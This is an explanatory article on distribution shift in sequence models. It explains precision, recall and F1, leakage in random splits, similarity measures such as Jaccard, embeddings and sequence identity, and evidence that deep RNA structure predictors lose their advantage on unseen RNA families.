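# How sequence models generalise under distribution shift: why gains on familiar data shrink or reverse on unfamiliar data

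## What does it mean to test a model on unfamiliar data?

A sequence model takes or produces an ordered string of symbols, such as the words of a sentence, the nucleotides of an RNA molecule or the amino acids of a protein. For example, a spam filter classifies an email, a translation program turns a sentence into another language, and an RNA structure predictor uses a molecule's sequence to predict which nucleotides will bind to each other when it folds. Generalisation is a model's ability to perform its task on examples it did not see in training. It is fairly easy to measure on examples similar to the training data, but harder on examples from elsewhere, because scores usually fall and the model that did better on familiar data sometimes does worse.

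### The held-out test

Developers train a sequence model on a training set, a collection of examples that usually come with the right answers. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers are close to the right ones. A model with enough parameters can memorise the training set, so a high score there is little evidence that it will do well on new examples. Developers therefore hold some examples back from training and score the finished model on this test set.

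For decades, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs for human language, tested models by splitting their data at random into a training part and a test part. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) trace this history in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. A random split comes with the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example in both parts is a separate draw from the same distribution. A distribution here is a rule that gives the probability P(x, y) of meeting each input x together with each answer y.

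The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* state that the average error on the test items is an unbiased estimate of the error on further data if the test items come from the distribution that the developer is interested in. The estimate may be too high or too low for a particular test set, but it is right on average.

That condition can easily fail. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected blood from university students instead. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. A random split of those samples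 would have produced a high test score, but the score would have measured how well the classifier separated patients from healthy students, not from healthy older men.

In language research, scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to more than 90 within a year. Hupkes and colleagues document many studies from the same period that found models that had top scores on random splits but did much worse when the genre, topic or population of writers changed.

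*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution (ID) when P(x, y) is the same for training and test, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is not. Nobody can write down P(x, y) for English sentences or for RNA, so researchers count test data as ID if they share the training data's source and process, and as OOD if either differs. OOD data are "near" if they still resemble the training data and "far" if they hardly do, depending on the similarity measure the researcher picks.

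Whether a test set is unfamiliar depends on the model's training data. The same thousand questions may be out of distribution for one model and in distribution for another that was trained on a broader collection. With large language models, researchers often can't tell which is the case, because developers seldom publish the training data. Hupkes and colleagues classify many such experiments as "assumed shift", meaning that the researchers assume the test data differ from the training data but have not checked.

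### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data people use it on. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* chapter raises the question of why data from one distribution should inform predictions about another. Without further assumptions, it need not. The textbook's chapter on shift gives an extreme example. Suppose that from tomorrow everything we used to call a cat is a dog, and vice versa. The pictures look the same as before, so no program that sees only the pictures can detect the change or adapt to it.

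Real shifts are milder. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, sorts them into three types by which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a program trained to judge from book reviews whether a customer is pleased might be tested on airline reviews.

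In label shift, the share of each answer changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. For example, a spam filter is trained on a mailbox where half the messages are spam, then used on one where a twentieth are.

In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. The right answer can also change over time. In the survey's example, a model that finished training before 2023 may still place the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain rather than Inter Miami.

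The names of these shifts can mislead because papers use them differently. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for the mascara case, which most other writers call concept shift. Tamang and colleagues recognise only two shifts, covariate and semantic, and count categories absent from the training data as semantic shift.

The type of shift affects how developers can correct for it. Under covariate shift, they can retrain the model and weight each training example by the probability of that input in the new data divided by its probability in the old. If kitchen appliances account for 10% of the training reviews and 50% of the new ones, each appliance review counts five times. Under label shift, developers can weight examples in the same way using the shares of the answers, which are much easier to estimate than the distribution of whole texts. Under concept shift, they can do little except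 collect new answers and keep training. Weighting also can't make up for inputs that had no chance of appearing in training, which is a problem for far OOD data. The probability of these inputs in the old data is zero, so their weight would be infinite, and there are no old examples of them to reweight.

In practice, the types of shift occur together. Moving from book reviews to airline reviews changes the vocabulary, very probably raises the share of complaints, and alters what some phrases imply. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that changes of domain mix types of shift, but they classify such experiments as covariate shift as long as the task stays the same.

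### Precision, recall, F1 and the threshold

Whether a model has handled a shift well depends on how it is scored. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, works when the possible answers are roughly balanced but is misleading when true items are rare. For example, an RNA strand of 100 nucleotides has 4,950 possible pairs, but at most 50 are real, because each nucleotide in a secondary structure can bind to only one partner. A program that predicted no pairs would therefore classify about 99% of the possible pairs correctly.

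For such tasks researchers count hits, misses and false alarms. Take an invented test set with 100 true items, of which a model finds 80 while raising 20 false alarms:

| | Model marks the item | Model leaves it unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| True item | 80 (found) | 20 (missed) |
| Not a true item | 20 (false alarms) | all the rest |

Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the true items that the model finds, also 80 of 100, or 0.80. Neither figure counts "all the rest", so the empty RNA prediction no longer gets credit for the thousands of pairs that do not exist.

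F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum, and here it is also 0.80. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55. Biologists usually call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". The paper on the RNA folding program *KnotAli* applies these formulas to base pairs, treating the pairs in the reference structure as the true items.

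Most models return a score for each item, and the user sets a threshold, the score above which an item counts as a positive prediction. Suppose that with a higher threshold, the model in the invented case finds 60 true items and raises 5 false alarms. Precision rises to 0.92, recall falls to 0.60, and F1 is 0.73. With a lower threshold, suppose it finds 95 and raises 60 false alarms. Precision is then 0.61, recall 0.95, and F1 0.75. The two F1 scores are almost equal, but most errors are missed items in the first case and false alarms in the second, so you cannot tell from a fall in F1 on unfamiliar data which kind of error has grown. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of true items in the data, so it can change even if the model treats each item just as before.

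### The gap of one model and the gain of one over another

The phrase "it generalises worse" can refer to either of two quantities. The generalisation gap is how far a single model's score falls from ID data to OOD data. A gain is one model's lead over another on the same test set. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Familiar data (ID) | Neighbouring data (near OOD) | Distant data (far OOD) |
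|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 81 | 55 |
| Model B | 88 | 80 | 63 |
| Gain of A over B | +4 | +1 | −8 |

Both models do worse at each step from familiar to neighbouring to distant data. The gap between familiar and distant data is 37 points for A and 25 for B. A's gain over B shrinks from +4 points on familiar data to +1 on neighbouring data, then becomes −8 on distant data. A reversal is a gain that is positive on ID data and negative on OOD data, so A's gain reverses on the distant data but only shrinks on the neighbouring data.

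The gain on unfamiliar data equals the gain on familiar data minus the difference between the two gaps. Here that gain is 4 − (37 − 25) = −8. The ranking therefore reverses only if A's gap exceeds B's by more than A's lead on familiar data. A model with the larger gap can still be the better choice on both kinds of data, and a model that scores 50 on every test has no gap but is still a poor choice. If these scores were plain accuracy on 1,000 test items, each would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the lead of +1 in the neighbouring column could easily be luck.

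A gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores can also be hard to interpret, because the unfamiliar test may simply be harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrate this with a model that scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on two others. On one of them, a model trained on that domain would have scored 80, so the shift accounts for only 5 of the 15 points lost. On the other, a model trained on that domain would have scored 70, so the original model does better despite the shift. Calderon and colleagues split the drop into the difference in difficulty between the domains and the loss relative to a model trained on the new domain. Across more than 14,000 domain shifts, with 21 models and seven tasks, they found that a large drop often reflects a harder domain rather than a failure to generalise. This comparison requires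 labelled data from the new domain, which is often unavailable.

Gains are much less affected by this problem because both models are tested on the same items. In the invented table, we can't tell how many of A's 37 lost points are due to a harder test, but A loses 12 more points than B, and that difference needs another explanation. Test difficulty can still affect gains, though. If a test is so hard that every model scores near the bottom, all leads shrink, whatever the models have learned.

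Calderon and colleagues also found a real reversal, though among models that are now outdated. The task was aspect-based sentiment analysis, in which a program must find the things a review mentions, such as a laptop's battery, and the opinion on each. RoBERTa, a small language model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled reviews, reached an F1 of 74.4 within its own domain and 47.2 in other domains. GPT-3.5, which saw only four worked examples in its prompt, scored 52.7 when the examples came from the test domain and 51.9 when they did not. The fine-tuned model therefore led by 21.7 points within its own domain but trailed by 4.7 in other domains. The ranking did not reverse on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the best fine-tuned model led GPT-4 by 4 points within its own domain and by 3 in other domains.

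The evidence from image recognition is more encouraging. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracies do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that model rankings largely do. Researchers built ImageNot, a noisy web dataset that matches the photograph collection ImageNet in size but differs from it as much as possible in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. The essay gives less reason for optimism about language models, since they train on vast crawls of the internet and a weaker model may lead merely because it has seen more material like the test.

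Anyone who picks a model from a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score, is relying on a gain measured on the leaderboard's data. That gain may vanish or reverse on other data. In *CoEval* (2026), the model that topped a ranking pooled over four domains was the best in only one of them. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, vary substantially between prompt categories.

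## How are test sets grouped by their similarity to the training data?

Researchers classify test data as near to or far from the training data by comparing the two sets' sources, words, or embeddings (lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text). For biological sequences, they compare the letters or the ancestry. These measures often disagree, and a careless split can leave copies of test items in the training set.

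### Near-copies in a random split

Biological sequences come in groups of homologs, which descend from a common ancestor and often still look alike. If a database contains the same RNA from 40 species of bacteria and a developer moves a random fifth of the database into the test set, about eight versions go to the test set and 32 stay in training. A model can then do well on the eight by repeating its answers for the 32, even if it has learned nothing about how RNA folds. The presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in the training data is called leakage. Teufel, Gíslason and colleagues (2023), in *GraphPart*, call random splitting "severely flawed" for biological sequences for this reason.

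In *QMAP*, Lavertu, Corbeil and Germain (2026) compared test and training sets of antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill bacteria. For each test peptide, they found the most similar training peptide and recorded the share of amino acids that matched. After a random split, the median was 90%, and at least a tenth of the test peptides had an identical sequence in the training set. After a split that kept similar peptides in the same set, the median was 50%.

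Random splits are still in use. *Differentiable RNA Secondary Structure Extraction for Deep Learning* (2026) uses a random 80/20 split of ArchiveII, a standard collection of RNAs with known structures. The paper acknowledges that homologs appear on both sides of the split and treats the result as an over-fitting experiment, not as evidence of generalisation.

Texts also leak between training and test sets, sometimes only in part. In one dataset for judging sentence similarity, each item consists of two sentences and a condition that names the aspect to compare. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) reports that only two complete test items also occur in the training set, but 27% of the test sentences and 41% of the conditions do. Checking only for complete duplicates would therefore make the split look clean.

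### Grouping by origin

The simplest approach is to split the data by a label that every example already carries, such as its website, dataset, species or date, then train on some values of that label and test on others. For example, *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) describes sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews and tested on tweets, product reviews, business reviews and financial news. For natural language inference, the models train on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from several genres. The out-of-distribution tests are SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and HANS, a set of pairs written to catch models that rely on words shared by the two sentences.

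This method needs no computation, but it does not measure similarity. Tweets and financial news both count as unfamiliar to a model trained on film reviews, and the method doesn't show which is further from the reviews. A new label also doesn't guarantee new content. If a model is trained on chimpanzee proteins and tested on human ones, many of the test sequences will be almost the same as those in training. If the training articles end in 2024 and the test articles begin in 2025, some test articles will repeat passages from the training set.

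### Counting shared words

A researcher can check for such repetition by counting words. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the number of elements they share divided by the number of distinct elements in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity score is 0 if two sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are the same. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, applied it to three collections of user requests that people had marked as safe or unsafe. They removed stop words (common words such as "how" and "a") and turned each request into a set of words. They then compared each test request with every training request and kept its highest score. They sorted the test requests into ten bins, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1.0, and called scores below 0.3 low, scores from 0.3 up to 0.7 moderate, and scores above that high.

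Without stop words, the invented test request "How do I kill a frozen process?" becomes {kill, frozen, process}, and the training request "How do I kill a process in Linux?" becomes {kill, process, Linux}. They share two of four distinct words, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. If no other training request scores higher, the test request goes into the 0.5–0.6 bin and counts as moderately similar.

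Word overlap misses paraphrases and can count a request with the opposite label as the closer match. For example, the training request "How do I stop a program that hangs?" means nearly the same as the test request but shares no content word with it, so it scores 0. "How do I kill a neighbour?" shares "kill" and scores 1/4, or 0.25, even though it is unsafe and the test request is harmless. Islam and Surdeanu also repeated the count with pairs of adjacent words, which is stricter because the words must appear in the same order.

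Islam and Surdeanu's results show that a test set's origin alone is a weak guide to its similarity to the training data. They treat AEGIS2.0 as out-of-domain for a model trained on WildGuardMix because the two are separate collections, but 10.2% of the AEGIS2.0 test requests have a similarity score of 0.9 or more against the WildGuardMix training set. The figure is still 8.8% when similarity is measured with word pairs, so most of these requests are probably near-copies and not requests that happen to share a few words. WildGuardMix merges several existing collections, which may explain the overlap. No WildGuardMix test request scores 0.7 or more against the AEGIS2.0 training data. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that overlap between the collections is limited, which is true of most test requests but not of the 10.2% in AEGIS2.0.

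Jaccard similarity also falls when one text is much longer than the other. If all five distinct words of a training request appear in a test request with fifty distinct words, the score is 5/50, or 0.1. The overlap coefficient avoids this by dividing the number of shared words by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1 here. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compares the two measures on sets of genes selected by language models and reports broadly similar results. The two measures would give very different results in a search for short texts copied into longer ones.

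### Distance between embeddings

Comparing embeddings can reveal a paraphrase because the network that computes them has learned to give similar numbers to texts that appear in similar contexts. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, grouped text examples by their similarity to the training data. They trained BERT, a small language model, on the fiction pairs in MNLI. They then computed the cosine similarity between the average embedding of the fiction examples and each example from four other genres: government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and the magazine *Slate*. They sorted each genre's examples by similarity and slid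 a window along the list to form groups of 10,000. They did the same with SNLI in groups of 20,000, and treated SNLI as the larger shift.

In three of the five cases (government, telephone and *Slate*), error rose as similarity to the training genre, fiction, decreased. For travel, error stayed within a narrow range. On SNLI, it fell, rose and fell again.

One likely reason is that the average is a crude summary of the training data. If the fiction examples form two clusters, the centre lies between them, where there may be no examples, and a test item inside one of the clusters looks distant although it has close neighbours. In an extreme case from the theoretical part of the same paper, Deng and colleagues analyse a simplified one-layer model trained on mutually perpendicular inputs. With four such inputs, each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to their average. A new input that points along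 the average has a similarity of 1, so by this measure it is more typical than any training input, but the model does no better than random guessing on it.

The scores also depend on the network that computes the embeddings. *Focus On Facts* (2026) reports cosine similarities for SNLI pairs before and after further training meant to make embeddings sensitive to facts. Afterwards, pairs in which one sentence follows from the other and pairs that contradict each other both had high similarity, and the difference between the two kinds shrank from 0.22 to 0.08. *FicSim* (2025) reports a comparison on long works of fiction in which 77% of the embedding models tracked a story's author or fandom (the fictional world it belongs to) better than its overall similarity to other stories. A test set that scores as distant on such a measure may differ from the training data mainly in who wrote it.

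### Clustering by sequence identity

Biologists align two sequences to compare them, writing one above the other with gaps where needed so that as many letters as possible match. Percent identity is the number of matches divided by a length, but researchers disagree about which length to use. Suppose a sequence of 60 letters and one of 100 overlap for 50 letters, of which 40 match. Dividing by the overlap gives 80%, dividing by the shorter sequence gives 67%, and dividing by the length of an alignment that covers both sequences in full gives at most 40%. With an 80% cut-off, the two sequences count as too similar under the first definition but not under the other two.

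Comparing every sequence with every other is slow, so many researchers use CD-HIT, a clustering program. It sorts the sequences by length and makes the longest one the representative of the first cluster. It then compares each remaining sequence with the existing representatives, adds it to the first cluster where identity exceeds the cut-off, and starts a new cluster if none matches. The researcher can then keep only the representatives, or keep every sequence and assign each whole cluster to either the training set or the test set.

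Keeping every sequence can put similar sequences in both the training and test sets, because CD-HIT compares sequences only with cluster representatives. With an 80% cut-off, a sequence that is 81% identical to a representative joins its cluster, while one that is 79% identical starts a new cluster. Those two sequences may be 95% identical to each other and still be split between the two sets. Teufel and colleagues found that assigning whole clusters failed to separate their protein datasets.

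Keeping only one representative of each cluster can also leave similar sequences in both the training and test sets. CD-HIT saves time by estimating identity from the number of short runs of letters that two sequences share. Qiu (2023), in *Sequence similarity governs generalizability of de novo deep learning models*, used CD-HIT to remove RNAs that were more than 80% identical. Three slower programs that aligned the sequences still found training sequences more than 80% identical to test sequences. Qiu suspects that CD-HIT's shortcut missed them.

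GraphPart, Teufel and colleagues' program, first aligns all pairs of sequences. It groups similar sequences, distributes the groups over the partitions, and then moves or deletes sequences until no two sequences in different partitions exceed the similarity cut-off. On the RNA datasets, it kept more than 95% of the sequences. The method can fail when similar sequences form one dense network. When Lavertu and colleagues ran it on their peptide database, the test set was empty. They instead divided the network into communities, chose some at random for the test set, and deleted every training peptide that was too similar to a test peptide.

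Sequence identity cut-offs differ between studies. *Rapid and accurate prediction of protein homo-oligomer symmetry with Seq2Symm* clusters proteins at 30% identity and contrasts this with the 50% used for ESM, a family of protein language models. The lower cut-off is stricter because it puts more distant relatives into the same cluster. *Bridging linguistic reasoning and biophysical reality toward peptide engineering* uses a cut-off of 80% for peptides of 8 to 10 amino acids, 70% for 11 to 20 and 50% for longer ones, because short sequences are more likely to match by chance.

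When each item in a dataset has two parts, each part needs its own similarity cut-off. LP-PDBBind is a dataset of proteins and the small molecules, or ligands, that bind to them. According to the *Addendum* to the paper on DataSAIL, another splitting program, LP-PDBBind limits protein identity between training and test data to 50% but allows a ligand similarity of up to 0.99. A test item can therefore have an unfamiliar protein and an almost identical ligand. DataSAIL minimises the total similarity between training and test data instead of capping the highest, so a few test items can remain very similar to training items.

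### A closed and an open test set

Even when a test set is well separated from the training data, its correct answers usually also appear in training. *GRIMM* (Babjac and Hoarfrost, 2026) builds one test set with answers that appear in training and another with new ones. The task is to predict an enzyme's EC number, a code for the chemical reaction it speeds up. The data come from bacterial and archaeal proteins in SwissProt, a curated database, and are grouped using existing clusters from UniRef50, whose threshold is 50% sequence identity.

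Babjac and Hoarfrost split each EC number separately. If its proteins fell into more than three clusters, about 80% of the clusters went to training, 10% to validation (data for tuning the model) and 10% to a test set called Test-1. With three clusters, each set received one. With two, one went to training and the other to Test-1. An EC number with only one cluster could not appear in both training and testing, so they called that cluster an orphan. They put 80% of the orphans into training and 20% into Test-2, and repeated the procedure five times with different clusters in each set.

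Test-1 is a closed set, because all its EC numbers occur in training. Test-2 is an open set, because none of them do. Babjac and Hoarfrost trained an existing predictor, CLEAN, on their training data and also tested it on two outside collections, New-392 and Price-149:

| Test set | Proteins | Average similarity to training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-1 (closed) | 24,617 | 38.8% | 0.859 |
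| Test-2 (open) | 420 | 31.8% | 0.619 |
| New-392 | 392 | 33.2% | 0.570 |
| Price-149 | 149 | 30.0% | 0.323 |

Random splits of the same sizes gave average similarities of 42.7% for Test-1 and 41.0% for Test-2, so the procedure did make the test proteins less similar to the training data, especially in Test-2. But these averages cover all pairs that could be aligned, so a test protein with one near-identical relative in training and thousands of distant ones would barely change them. The highest-match measure in QMAP would reveal such a protein. The separation also applies only within each EC number, so a cluster whose members have two different EC numbers could still end up in both the training and test data.

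CLEAN's score may have fallen from 0.859 to 0.619 because the sequences in Test-2 are less similar to the training data, because their EC numbers are new, or both. Even the 0.619 is puzzling, because CLEAN gives a new protein the EC number whose known proteins lie closest to it. Babjac and Hoarfrost do not explain how it could predict an EC number that was absent from training.

They also argue that training on the stricter split improves generalisation, but the evidence is mixed. A version of CLEAN trained on a larger, less carefully separated dataset scored 0.499 on New-392, against 0.570 for the GRIMM version. On Price-149 the version trained on the larger dataset did better, scoring 0.452 against 0.323. The stricter split gave a more realistic test, since the Test-2 score was close to the New-392 score, but it did not reliably produce a better model.

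### Holding out whole families

Sequences can drift so far apart that percent identity no longer reveals their relationship. RNA molecules do this easily, because their structure depends on which letters pair up, and G–C, C–G, A–U and U–A pairs can replace one another. Compare two invented RNAs:

- GGCACUUCGGUGCC
- CAUGAUUCGUCAUG

The two sequences match at only 4 of 14 positions, or 29%. In each, the first five letters can pair with the last five in reverse order, so both can fold into the same hairpin, with UUCG as its loop. An 80% identity filter would allow one in the training set and the other in the test set.

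Biologists group RNAs into families, sets of homologous sequences that share a structure. Rfam, the largest database of these families, contained 4,178 of them in release 15.0, according to *Deep Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Determination*. In a family hold-out, the researcher removes one family, trains on the rest, tests on the missing family, and repeats this for each family. *Machine Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Prediction* (2025), a review, calls this the gold standard for deep learning models, whose scores usually drop sharply on it. *RIBOSPAN* (2026) includes one test whose training and evaluation collections share RNA families, and another that leaves the test family out of training.

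Family labels have limits as well. *Comprehensive benchmarking of large language models for RNA secondary structure prediction* runs the test on the nine families of ArchiveII and describes it as removing most, but not all, of the homology. Nine is also a small sample of the 4,178 families. Two families with no known common ancestor can also contain similar structures. Among test RNAs with the same sequence similarity to the training data, Qiu found that models did better on those whose structures were also similar to the training data.

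Researchers can apply several filters at once, but this shrinks the test set. *Zero-shot benchmarking of RNA language models in structural, functional, and evolutionary learning* starts with 70 test structures. It caps their sequence identity to the validation set at 80%, caps their 3D structural similarity, and then excludes shared Rfam families. The strictest subset has only 15 structures, too few to distinguish models that perform similarly.

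### When nobody can inspect the training data

All these procedures assume the researcher has the training data. Developers pre-train many current models on a huge unlabelled collection, then fine-tune them on a smaller labelled set. Researchers usually separate the test set only from the labelled set. For instance, Deng and colleagues measured distance from the fiction examples, but BERT's developers had already trained it on Wikipedia and thousands of books.

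For protein language models, the main obstacle is the size of the pre-training data. The largest dataset in the GraphPart tests has 30,046 proteins, or about 450 million pairs. A collection of 50 million proteins has more than a quadrillion pairs, and Teufel and colleagues consider all-against-all methods infeasible at that scale. Comparing a few hundred test proteins with the whole collection takes far less computation, but it still requires fast search programs that can miss relatives. Leakage from pre-training is milder than ordinary leakage, because the model has seen the test sequence but not its label. It may still improve test results, since the model may have learned the patterns of that sequence's family.

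Leakage can occur even when researchers are very careful and the data are public. *Deep Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Determination* presents a test set of 89 structures with no detectable relative in Rfam. Several of these structures, including an RNA that binds the dye malachite green, were nevertheless in bpRNA-1m, which was part of the training data for all five models tested. Rfam served as a proxy for the training data, but bpRNA-1m also contains structures that match no Rfam family.

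The training data of large commercial language models are usually secret, but researchers can still test these models on items written after training ended. This is a hold-out by date and has the weaknesses described above.

### What "near" and "far" mean across studies

The labels rank test sets by similarity within a study, but often have no common scale between studies. Islam and Surdeanu call a Jaccard score of 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, while *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a study of automatically generated inference examples, describes similarities of 0.02 to 0.03 as moderate overlap. The 2026 study compares whole datasets instead of individual texts, and uses TF-IDF, which counts each word but gives less weight to words that occur in many of the datasets. A word that occurs in all seven datasets gets a weight of log(7/7), which is zero, so the everyday words they share contribute nothing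 to the score. Scores are therefore tiny even when the texts are very similar.

Percentage-identity cut-offs are not directly comparable between proteins and RNA. Proteins have twenty common letters and RNA has four, so if all letters were equally frequent, two unrelated proteins would match by chance at about a twentieth of their positions and two unrelated RNAs at about a quarter. An 80% cut-off for RNA therefore cannot be judged laxer than a 30% cut-off for proteins just because the number is higher. The 80% figure is the lowest cut-off that CD-HIT allows for RNA and DNA, not a biological boundary.

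A cut-off is easier to interpret if it reflects the data people will use the model on. Lavertu and colleagues used Peptide Atlas, a large collection of natural peptides, to represent the sequences that users would want to screen, and computed each peptide's highest identity to their own database. For 99% of the peptides it was at most 61.5%, so they set the cut-off at 60%. A test peptide at this cut-off is about as unfamiliar as the closest natural peptides a user is likely to screen, and most natural peptides will be even less familiar.

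## What happens when RNA structure predictors meet new RNA families?

Deep networks trained on other members of an RNA's family predict its structure much better than older programs do. On new families, most of them lose this advantage, and some do worse than the older programs. RNA is an unusually clean test of such reversals because biologists have already sorted known RNAs into families, and because the older programs rely mainly on laboratory measurements and so provide a baseline that barely depends on the training set.

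### The task and the competing programs

An RNA's secondary structure is the set of nucleotide pairs that form when the strand folds back on itself. The pairs can be G–C, A–U or the weaker G–U. Sequencing RNA is cheap, but working out its structure in the laboratory is slow. According to *Machine Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Prediction*, fewer than 0.01% of the millions of RNAs in RNAcentral, a large sequence database, have an experimentally confirmed structure. Programs therefore try to predict the pairs from the sequence alone.

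Physics-based programs such as RNAfold and RNAstructure search for the fold with the lowest free energy, which should be the most stable. They estimate each fold's energy by adding up the energies of its small pieces. For the hairpin GGCACUUCGGUGCC, whose first five letters pair with its last five, the sum is roughly four terms for stacked neighbouring pairs plus a penalty for the UUCG loop. Chemists estimated these terms, known as the Turner parameters, by melting short synthetic RNAs.

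There are far too many possible folds to check one by one, so the programs use dynamic programming, which solves short stretches first and builds longer ones from them. The simplest version, from the 1970s, maximises the number of pairs instead of the stability. If S(i, j) is the largest number of pairs possible between positions i and j, then

S(i, j) = max { S(i+1, j), max over k of [1 + S(i+1, k−1) + S(k+1, j)] }

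In a stretch of RNA that starts at nucleotide i, either i stays unpaired or it pairs with some nucleotide k, which splits the rest of the stretch into the part inside the pair and the part after it. RNAfold and RNAstructure apply the same idea to energies. The split only works if pairs never cross, so these programs cannot predict pseudoknots, which are folds with crossing pairs. The best of these programs find about 70% of known pairs.

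Older statistical programs, such as CONTRAfold and ContextFold, still use dynamic programming but learn the weights of the structural pieces from known structures. ContextFold has about 70,000 such weights.

Most deep networks, including SPOT-RNA and UFold, do not use the energies. They learn from known structures to score every possible pair in an n × n table, and a separate step turns the table into a structure. *Differentiable RNA Secondary Structure Extraction for Deep Learning* describes one such step. It deletes chemically unlikely pairs and pairs that score below a threshold, usually 0.5. It then accepts the pair with the highest remaining score, removes every other pair that involves either nucleotide, and repeats.

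Developers first train an RNA language model on unlabelled sequences by hiding some of the nucleotides, often 15%, and training the model to fill them in. They then train a smaller network on known structures to predict base pairs from the model's embeddings.

New families also matter most in practice. A biologist can align an RNA from a known family with its relatives and infer their shared structure. This is more accurate than any prediction from a single sequence, so a program that works only on known families has little use.

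The physics-based standard still depends somewhat on data. *Comprehensive benchmarking of large language models for RNA secondary structure prediction* includes the objection that people refined these programs over many years while looking at known structures, and that nobody can remove a family from what those people learned. This probably gives the programs some advantage on well-known families, but it matters less for RNAs that resemble nothing in the databases.

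### Two early warnings

Szikszai, Wise and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for RNA secondary structure prediction (probably) do not generalize*, built a deliberately simple model to show how easy it is to score well on known families. A small network estimated, for each nucleotide i, the probability ŷ(i) that it is paired. They converted this into an energy adjustment

ΔG′(i) = m log[2 − ŷ(i)] + b

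and passed it to RNAstructure, which then folded the RNA as usual. With m = 1.8 and b = −0.6, values that other researchers had found for real laboratory data, a nucleotide that the network considers paired becomes cheaper to pair.

They tested the model on 3,865 RNAs from nine ArchiveII families, once with random splits and once with each family held out in turn. These are F1 scores for three of the families and the mean over all nine:

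| Family | RNAstructure alone | With network, random splits | With network, family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5S rRNA | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| tRNA | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| tmRNA | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Mean of nine | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The network improves RNAstructure's score by 12 points on familiar families and lowers it by 10 on new ones. Every RNA is tested once under each procedure and only the training data changes, so a harder test cannot explain the drop. Training for too long cannot explain it either, because when 5S rRNA was the family left out of training, the score on it was poor at every stage.

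Szikszai and colleagues also retrained two published deep models with one family left out of the training data. MXfold2, which combines a neural network with the Turner energies, averaged 0.51 and UFold averaged 0.44, both below RNAstructure's 0.60. The researchers concede that the test is severe, because eight families provide very little training data.

Szikszai and colleagues compared published scores for SPOT-RNA because its developers had not released the code needed to retrain it. SPOT-RNA led RNAfold by 0.58 to 0.49 on its own test set, but trailed by 0.60 to 0.62 on bpRNA-new, a collection of families discovered later. SPOT-RNA's own score rose slightly between the two sets, so its generalisation gap alone would not have shown that it had lost its lead over RNAfold, whose score rose by 0.13.

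Real RNA data don't show whether networks fail because they can't learn folding or because the known structures are such an unbalanced sample. To separate these explanations, Flamm, Wielach and colleagues (2022), in *Caveats to Deep Learning Approaches to RNA Secondary Structure Prediction*, used RNAfold to fold artificial sequences and treated its predictions as the truth, so a network only had to imitate a known set of rules.

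Flamm and colleagues then copied the bias of bpRNA, the most popular training collection. Over 90% of its more than 100,000 structures come from four kinds of RNA (three ribosomal RNAs and tRNA). For each bpRNA structure of suitable length, they generated a new sequence that folds into it, or nearly so. This made the sequences as varied as possible while keeping bpRNA's shapes. They trained a copy of SPOT-RNA's network on most of this set. They tested it on further sequences made in the same way and on shuffled versions of those sequences, which had the same composition but folded into a much wider range of shapes.

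They scored the network with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is close to the square root of precision times recall when nearly all possible pairs are absent. After a brief warm-up on random sequences, the network scored 0.46 on both test sets, so neither was harder for it. Full training raised the score to 0.86 on the familiar shapes but only to 0.52 on the shuffled sequences. RNAfold supplied the target structures for both sets, so the rule linking sequence to structure was the same. The network had mostly learned the collection's shapes, which did not help it on the shuffled sequences.

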